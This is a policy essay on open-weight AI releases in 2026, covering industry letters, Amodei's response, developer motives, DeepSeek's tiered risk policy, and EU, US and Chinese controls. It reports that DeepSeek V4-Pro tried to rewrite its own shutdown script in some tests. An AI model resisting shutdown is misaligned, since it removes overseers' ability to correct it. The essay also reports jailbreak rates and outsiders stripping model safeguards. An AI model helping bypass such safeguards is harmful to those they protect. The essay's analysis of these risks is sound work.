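A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, led to the most prominent defence of open weights so far. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model's strength alarmed Silicon Valley and that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories. On 24 July, a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the administration not to restrict open models. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that the letter began with 25 signatories and that OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. It had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

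Much of the letter is about prices, competition and American leadership. Its safety argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Closed models leave advanced AI in the hands of a few providers.
2. Each provider is a single point of failure, because attackers can breach a closed model and outsiders may not notice when it goes wrong.
3. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
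4. Open weights supply those models and let many more people find and correct weaknesses in them.
5. Governments should therefore not prohibit open weights, and should base protections on demonstrated harms.

Events six weeks earlier support the claim about single points of failure. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had no practical way to check users' nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model would have kept working. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed off for 18 days, according to *Model Panic* by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours open development. About 100 cybersecurity leaders complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

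Open weights only partly solve the problem of concentration. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so everyone else depends on those few continuing to publish. R Street Institute notes that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Under such limits, users abroad would keep the copies they had but get no better ones.

Defenders need strong tools, and the Hugging Face breach shows that closed services can fail them. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions after American services had refused the work. Closed developers could also approve such requests faster, so the need for equal tools supports open weights only where those developers cannot or will not do so.

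The weakest step is the letter's comparison with open-source software, which it uses to argue that transparency can be safer than secrecy. A flaw in Linux puts the people running it at risk, so they have good reason to install the fix. If researchers find that an open model readily helps attackers, its developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Scrutiny protects honest users against hidden faults in a model but does little to protect third parties from attackers who prefer the faulty version.

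Waiting for demonstrated harms is also riskier with open weights than with most products, since nobody can withdraw the model after the harm occurs. The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It does not name any capability so dangerous that a company should keep the weights private.

OpenAI and Google signed this letter while keeping their best models closed. These positions are consistent, because the signatories oppose government restrictions but do not promise to release their own models. For the same reason, their signatures are not evidence that they think publishing the strongest models is safe.

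### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it trained in secret for its own army. His second concern is misuse and models that act against their users' wishes. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect, because developers can hardly monitor or recall them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely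 to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He admitted that the testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten everyone.

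He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control over their own systems, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Biology worried him most. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when governments hurry, as they did with Covid vaccines. This is a good answer to the claim about equal tools, because giving both sides the same model leaves the defender behind if an attack takes weeks and the defence takes years.

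Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals will install security patches or how many defenders will use the model, and the balance between attack and defence also depends on these. His position is also less permissive than "no ban" suggests. If the law requires models to pass a safety test, it prohibits publishing the weights of any model with dangerous skills that fails because users can remove its safeguards.

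Even so, he is close to some principled defenders of openness. The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence, as they would with speech or electricity. But its author rejects a commitment to publishing everything, and would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release, with the findings shared with government institutes. The remaining dispute is over inconclusive evaluations. The commentary would let the developer publish, whereas someone who shares Amodei's fears about biology would want it to wait.

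### The charge against Anthropic

Critics had a simpler explanation for Anthropic's missing signature. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source". Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark said open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. The Next Web adds that the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which would give Anthropic a direct commercial grievance.

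It also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company had protested that the government's order was disproportionate because other models, including GPT-5.5, already had the same capability. That is a marginal-risk argument, much like those releasers make. But Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model that it could monitor and withdraw, which is consistent with opposing the publication of similar weights.

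Amodei answered that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition and that this had "never been my goal". His opposition to the ban is better evidence of his motives than this assurance, since Anthropic would have gained from a ban. But limits on chips and distillation would hurt the same Chinese competitors, and mandatory tests would be hardest to pass for companies that publish weights. The charge therefore plausibly explains why Anthropic is comfortable with its position. It doesn't weaken the argument about biology, which would be just as strong if it came from someone with no commercial interest.

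Many on the other side have financial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run open models. Kai-Fu Lee, who said the missing signatures were more interesting than the ones on the letter, founded the open-model company 01.AI.

### Tests that tell the explanations apart

Since stated reasons are cheap and interests are everywhere, conduct is a better guide. The three explanations predict different behaviour.

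| Test | Optimistic outlier | Principled dissenter | Commercial releaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | Publishes them, expecting good results | Publishes them, even if the results are bad | Publishes the flattering ones |
| Conditions for not releasing | Names a level of danger | Names a higher level, or none | Keeps them vague, or copies its rivals |
| New evidence of danger | Becomes more cautious | Changes only if the evidence is very strong | Follows the market |
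| Profit from openness | Would publish at a loss | Would publish at a loss | Publishes only when it pays |
| Who bears the harm | Would publish even if it had to pay for the damage | Would publish even if it had to pay for the damage | Would stop if it had to pay for enough of the damage |

The last test currently works poorly because people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophic misuse of any of these models. A releaser can therefore be badly wrong and suffer little for it, which is a reason to expect optimism even from sincere companies.

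**Meta**'s motives look mostly commercial. It published trials of Llama 3.1's usefulness to attackers and has written conditions for withholding a model. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that its independent board will also be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. But Meta returned to open weights after the evidence of danger had grown. In July 2025, Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for choosing carefully what to open, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. By August 2026, the month of Meta's return, AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions, according to a critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

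Meta's market position explains this better. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg's views on distillation have also changed with the company's position. In the 2026 essay he defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", whereas Llama 2's licence had forbidden people to use the model's outputs to improve other language models. This doesn't prove that he is insincere about concentrated power, but Meta has acted on that concern mainly when it was behind its competitors.

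**DeepSeek** fits principled dissent better, though its principle has been openness itself more than any view about risk. Liang promised in 2024 that the company would not switch to closed source. Fortune (2026) reports that he pledged in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing open models. Such a promise is more convincing when made to people who are about to invest. DeepSeek gives up some revenue by releasing its models, since businesses that run them on their own machines pay it nothing. But in the leaked transcript that The Low Down translated, Liang says that selling access to the models could support the company if progress stopped. Openness helps bring in those customers, which makes up for some of the lost revenue.

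DeepSeek has improved its evaluations. It published R1's safety results only after the release, but in 2026 it commissioned Concordia AI to examine its V4-Pro model (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the company's filters and in 12 per cent with them. A week later, DeepSeek adopted a policy of not publishing any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). If it keeps to that policy, evidence of danger can now change its decisions, which was hard to say in 2024.

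Z.ai comes closest to being the optimistic outlier. It acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help attackers, said it wanted to help defenders, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. A company that published on principle whatever the risk would have had no reason to wait. Z.ai seems to have wrongly thought that two weeks of extra work was enough, and outsiders supplied the clearest public evidence that it was not. Even Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who found the model's safeguards easy to bypass, accepted that defenders could benefit from it.

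Commercial motives also played a part. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, it cited the American order against Fable 5 as proof that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 per cent. The licence for GLM-5.3 also suggests a commercial motive. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* notes that it is not the standard MIT licence. According to IT Home's report on *GLM-5.3*, an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service. This may inconvenience the largest cloud companies, which compete with Z.ai for customers, but a criminal group can run its own copy without a review.

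**OpenAI** did best on published evaluations because of its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. But it gave up little by publishing a model weaker than its own products, and it gained goodwill. It has not published the weights of any model that would compete with its best. AI Frontiers described this pattern in 2025 as an unspoken consensus among American companies, "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". OpenAI is therefore a commercial releaser with real safety limits. It is not dissenting from other developers' caution when it releases open models, since it is one of the cautious developers itself.

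The unilateralist's curse explains much about only one of the four companies, Z.ai, and even there profit favoured release as well as over-optimism. Appeals to conformity are therefore likely to achieve less with these companies than the theory suggests. Evidence might persuade Z.ai and perhaps now DeepSeek. Meta would probably respond more to liability, or to customers who refuse to use a model without a published safety report.

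### When acting alone was right

A releaser could accept all this and still object that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if everyone in the past had followed the principle of conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it would be wrong to publish the papers, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

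*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. It notes that the 2013 version of the paper admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and adds examples such as Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. Punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold dissenters back, so on this view another rule in favour of deference would slow progress in almost every field.

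Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. The right group to consult might also include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to publish. And even if the unilateralist's curse did good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, it may do harm where that deference has faded. They suspect this has happened in science, where prizes now reward originality and being first.

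AI in 2026 seems to be such a field. A company that publishes a strong model attracts users and recruits, and its share price sometimes rises. In China it may also gain national prestige. Developers show little excess caution for a bold releaser to correct, at least outside the few American companies with the strongest models.

The historical examples also differ from a release of weights. Tubman and Schindler defied people whose aims were evil, so the assumption of a common aim fails. The same may be true of Ellsberg, as the commenter on the essay argues, because many officials who kept the secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Semmelweis shared his colleagues' aims, but a hospital that tried handwashing could stop if it failed, whereas a release of weights can't be reversed. The essay also lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American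 missiles was false. He acted alone to prevent an irreversible step, so his example supports withholding at least as much as releasing.

Bostrom and colleagues give a closer parallel themselves. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion, and chose to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which helped to start Britain's programme. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Developers rely on the same kind of guess when they publish because they are sure that a rival soon will.

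The essay accepts that weapons technology and similar fields are exceptions that warrant particular caution. It argues that people who want others to hold back should point to specific harms rather than a general suspicion of acting alone. This is fair, because a cautious developer should be able to say what it fears a given model would let people do.

### Are the withholders too pessimistic?

The most cautious developer can misjudge a release as badly as the boldest. Its error usually matters less, because others can publish what it withholds. But the first company to reach a capability decides alone, and if it is too pessimistic, everyone else goes without the capability until a rival catches up. A pessimistic developer can also stop others from releasing their models by persuading a government to impose its view.

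OpenAI was probably too pessimistic about GPT-2, and the public debate may have obscured this. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for publishing the model because that side had received little thoughtful attention. But withholders do not always exaggerate the risks, since the developers that withheld image generators in 2022 were right to fear abuse.

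R Street Institute argues that Anthropic was wrong to assume that limiting access to one model, Mythos Preview, would contain its abilities. Within weeks, the security companies AISLE and Vidoc reported comparable results from older open-weight models working together. The Japanese developer Sakana AI reported that its system, Fugu, matched the performance of Mythos and Fable by coordinating several agents. These results suggest that the restriction gave less protection than it seemed to. They are weaker evidence that it was pointless, because the main advance Anthropic withheld was the ability to build working attacks rather than recognise flaws. The institute also reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to strip the safety controls from GLM-5.2, which suggests that the fears had some basis.

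Developers that withhold weights should face the same tests as those that release them. OpenAI loosened its restrictions on GPT-2 within months, and Anthropic did the same with its Mythos-class models. But OpenAI did so after others had published similar models, and Anthropic had a product to sell. Amodei wants testing to decide how dangerous open weights are, but in his statement he doesn't name a result that would lead Anthropic to publish the weights of one of its own strong models. If Anthropic named such a result, outsiders could check whether its caution depends on evidence, just as they can with a releaser that says what it would refuse to publish.

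## Limits that could bind the developer most willing to release

If six developers could each publish an equally dangerous model within a year, and each is independently 30 per cent likely to do so, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. A rule that stops three of them would lower this only to 66 per cent, and a rule that stops five would still leave a 30 per cent chance. The effect of a limit on open release therefore depends mainly on whether it binds the developer most willing to publish.

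The developer most willing to release is probably Chinese at the moment, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe as well as DeepSeek in China. The grades cover safety practices in general, not willingness to publish weights. Still, a limit on one country's companies could leave a careless developer elsewhere free to release its models.

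### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy. This was a large change for the company. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* had reported that DeepSeek appeared to have released its V3.2 model without any safety testing.

DeepSeek's policy covers four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each domain, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assigns one of three tiers, as 程 describes. It will approve hosted access and open weights separately, so it could offer a model on its website but not for download.

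| Tier | The model's level in a domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, protections that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
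| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after all protections. An L3 result in one domain puts the whole model under the strictest rule, even if its results in the other three are unremarkable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 魏's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

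Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without the filters that protect its own service. The requirement is valuable because R1 gave unsafe replies to 4 per cent of jailbreak questions with the filter and 86 per cent without it. It is less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which staff also trained the model not to refuse.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 reports that it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek has separated the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases, but they all work for the same company.

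GLM-5.3 shows how the tiers might work. Suppose Z.ai had applied DeepSeek's rules in August, using the scores it published for hacking.

| Test | Strongest earlier open model in Z.ai's table (Kimi K3) | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in Z.ai's table | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (%) | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | L2 |
| CyberGym (%) | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | L3 |

Z.ai chooses the tests that determine the tier. Based on ExploitBench, it would have needed a red-line analysis and its committee's approval, and based on CyberGym, it would also have had to find a safety margin. A careful evaluator would give CyberGym less weight because the best models are close to its practical ceiling, but a company in a hurry could do the same for a worse reason.

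### A baseline that rivals can move

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 60 on a hacking test. The best open-weight model scores 54 and the best closed one scores 78, which puts DeepSeek's model in L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 62, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. DeepSeek can now publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though its own model hasn't changed.

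Publishing an L1 model usually adds little risk because it cannot raise the best score among the models people can download. But if the rival's model has already crossed DeepSeek's red line, DeepSeek would be adding a second dangerous model, perhaps one that is cheaper to run or easier to use, without having to assess whether it was too dangerous.

The upper boundary depends on the models that closed developers offer to the public. A model that scores 80 is in L3 when the best of these scores 78, but falls to L2 once OpenAI or Anthropic offers one that scores 90. If closed developers keep their strongest models off their public services, the boundary may stay lower and DeepSeek may face the strictest rule sooner. Their restraint would then make DeepSeek more cautious, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

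L3 may rarely apply, because open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months. DeepSeek may also rarely reach L2 in hacking. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in July, it was weaker than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 has since raised the open-weight baseline considerably. DeepSeek could therefore improve its next model a great deal and still be in L1.

The red lines are the part of the policy that should not change in response to rivals' releases. DeepSeek also promises to record how much each release adds to risk, both on its own and cumulatively. If the company acts on that record, this addresses the problem of many small additions. However, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. DeepSeek's model cards will summarise test results and give reasons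 for each release, so outsiders will learn that the company found a margin but may be unable to check its size.

The policy's larger weakness is that it binds only DeepSeek. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such policies before DeepSeek published its own, and none was Chinese. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, did sign the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which developers agreed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped that more Chinese signatures would lay the groundwork for a global industry consensus. Despite signing, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay, with safeguards that outsiders found weak.

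More caution from already cautious developers does not solve this problem. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to 刘, but Moonshot and Z.ai can publish whatever they like in the meantime.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Publishing a model's weights where Europeans can download them can count as placing it on the market. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The amendments that the European Commission proposed that November would mainly have delayed the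 rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and left these duties in place.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Llama 3.1 405B is well above this threshold, but the stronger DeepSeek-V3 used roughly 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold based on computation will miss more strong models.

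The Act requires developers to reduce risk, but it does not name a level of danger at which they must keep their weights private. The Commission can challenge a developer's judgment and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission real influence over Mistral, which is French, and Meta, which earns a great deal in Europe. A Chinese start-up with few European customers has less to lose. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

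A developer can also exclude Europe from its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. That might satisfy the law, but it would not stop an attacker in another country, or one in Europe who ignored the licence. Strict regulation has also not yet made Mistral, Europe's leading developer, careful. The company came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, although the institute published its grades a month before the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models.

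### American proposals and Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted published weights, so an American company might have needed permission to move a model's weights to its own data centre abroad, but not to publish them. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have extended the exemption to more closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

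Kimi K3 revived the issue in July 2026. In June, *Red Lines* (2026) had called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American national security and counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. The administration has talked of sanctions and other action against open models, but this does not seem to have led to a general ban.

Sanctions could not have withdrawn K3. They might influence the next release of a company that needs American customers, investors or chips, but only if the company knows what it must do to avoid sanctions. Punishing Moonshot for building a strong model, or for distillation, gives it no reason to test its next model more carefully. And if there are seven capable developers, sanctioning one still leaves the other six free to release their models.

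Washington could also order American hosting sites to remove Chinese models. Users would then have to download them from a site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. This would inconvenience casual users, including many researchers and small companies, far more than it would a determined attacker.

Limits on chip exports affect all Chinese developers at once. They can delay a dangerous model, but they do not stop a company from publishing it. They may even encourage open releases. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China supports open weights partly to offset its shortage of computing power.

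### What Beijing could do

The Chinese government has direct authority over Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cheung and Wang think it is moving towards a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected a crackdown since R1, yet open releases have continued. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that government support had played a substantial part in China's open-weight development, but saw no guarantee that it would continue.

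On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). They invited comments until 15 November but required companies to register exports of those technologies immediately. The controls would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would therefore give China a legal way to stop a company from publishing a model's weights abroad while still letting it sell access to the model.

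For now, the government does not seem to want to use it that way. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could export essentially as soon as they had filed. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. Six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after registration began.

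The proposed list could still become a serious limit. It would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 can find flaws and build working attacks, so officials could argue that publishing a similar model exports one or both of these technologies. But the ministry said that the controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies, and a company could argue that a finished model is such a product. Until officials decide such a case, developers cannot know whether the list applies to their models.

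The draft also reflects China's national interests, which only partly overlap with everyone else's safety. It would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", even harmless ones, but might allow the export of a dangerous model trained on public text. Keeping a model inside China would not reliably contain it either, because if many domestic companies had copies of the weights, any one of them could leak them, as happened with LLaMA.

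### Testing that both countries would accept

Amodei's proposal to test all strong models before release depends on including Chinese developers. If only American developers had to pass, Meta might have to withhold its next open model. People would then download one from China's Moonshot instead, and the best capability available to the public would hardly change.

A workable agreement would need common tests, a level of danger above which nobody publishes weights, and an authority in each country that can stop a release. It would have to cover modified copies, since users can remove a model's refusals. Each country could test its own developers' models, so no company would have to give unreleased weights to a foreign government.

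A national institute might go easy on a favoured company. If the model's weights are open, other countries can check the results by repeating the tests after release, as American and British institutes tested Kimi K3. They would discover any cheating too late to stop that release, but the offending country would know that others might respond by leaving the agreement.

The commerce ministry's spokesperson warned that AI for writing malicious code could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained it, and called for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI and the loss of control over it. These statements give some grounds for hope. Biology is probably the best place to start cooperating, because neither government gains if a small group can make a virus, whereas both have uses for hacking tools and may not want to reveal how good their models are.

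China would also give up more than the United States by agreeing to limits on open release, because its companies rely more on it. It might reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously access to chips. But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. His two proposals may each make sense, but restricting chips makes the limits on open release harder to negotiate.

### Which limits reach whom

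As of early December 2026, no limit is both strong enough to stop a dangerous release and clearly intended to be used against the developers most willing to publish.

| Limit | Chinese releasers | American releasers | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | DeepSeek only, at its own discretion | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they offer models in the EU, but fines may have little effect | Yes, if they offer models in the EU | Yes |
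| Chinese export controls | Yes, but now only registration; automatic licences planned for open releases | No | No |
| American controls on exporting weights | No special rule for published weights | No special rule for published weights | No special rule for published weights |
| American chip controls | Yes, but they slow development without stopping releases | No | No |
| Binding international tests before release | Do not exist | Do not exist | Do not exist |

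### Objections to binding limits

Amodei was right that a ban on using Chinese models would not stop attackers from using them. A government may still have good reasons to bar its own offices from using a model that attackers can easily hijack, but that protects the offices rather than the public. Limits on publication avoid this problem because they keep the weights from everyone, including attackers.

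Limits on publication could entrench large companies. If a full set of safety tests cost $5 million, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 million model but nearly double the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek's base model reportedly cost. The best answer is to require expensive tests only when a cheap first test shows that a model may be dangerous, and to have public institutes run them for small developers. Closed models would still pass more easily because their developers can monitor users. This would give those developers a commercial advantage, but it would result from a real difference in risk.

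In the United States, free-speech law is another obstacle. An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though it accepted that what code does can matter when the government regulates it. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers weights, which are numbers that no person can read as an argument. A requirement to get permission before publishing would be harder to defend than liability for harm afterwards, but by the time liability applies, nobody can recall the model. The First Amendment would not stop China from restricting its own developers.

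The hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* shows how this problem can combine with the last objection, that copies already exist. In 1979 the American government won a court order stopping the magazine from publishing, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A limit on an AI model would be equally futile once anyone could download an equivalent. The objection is therefore usually correct about limits on models that are already matched by public ones, but it is weaker against limits on new models, which can have abilities that existing copies lack. Although GLM-5.2 was already public in August, withholding GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, would still have kept the stronger model from attackers for a while.
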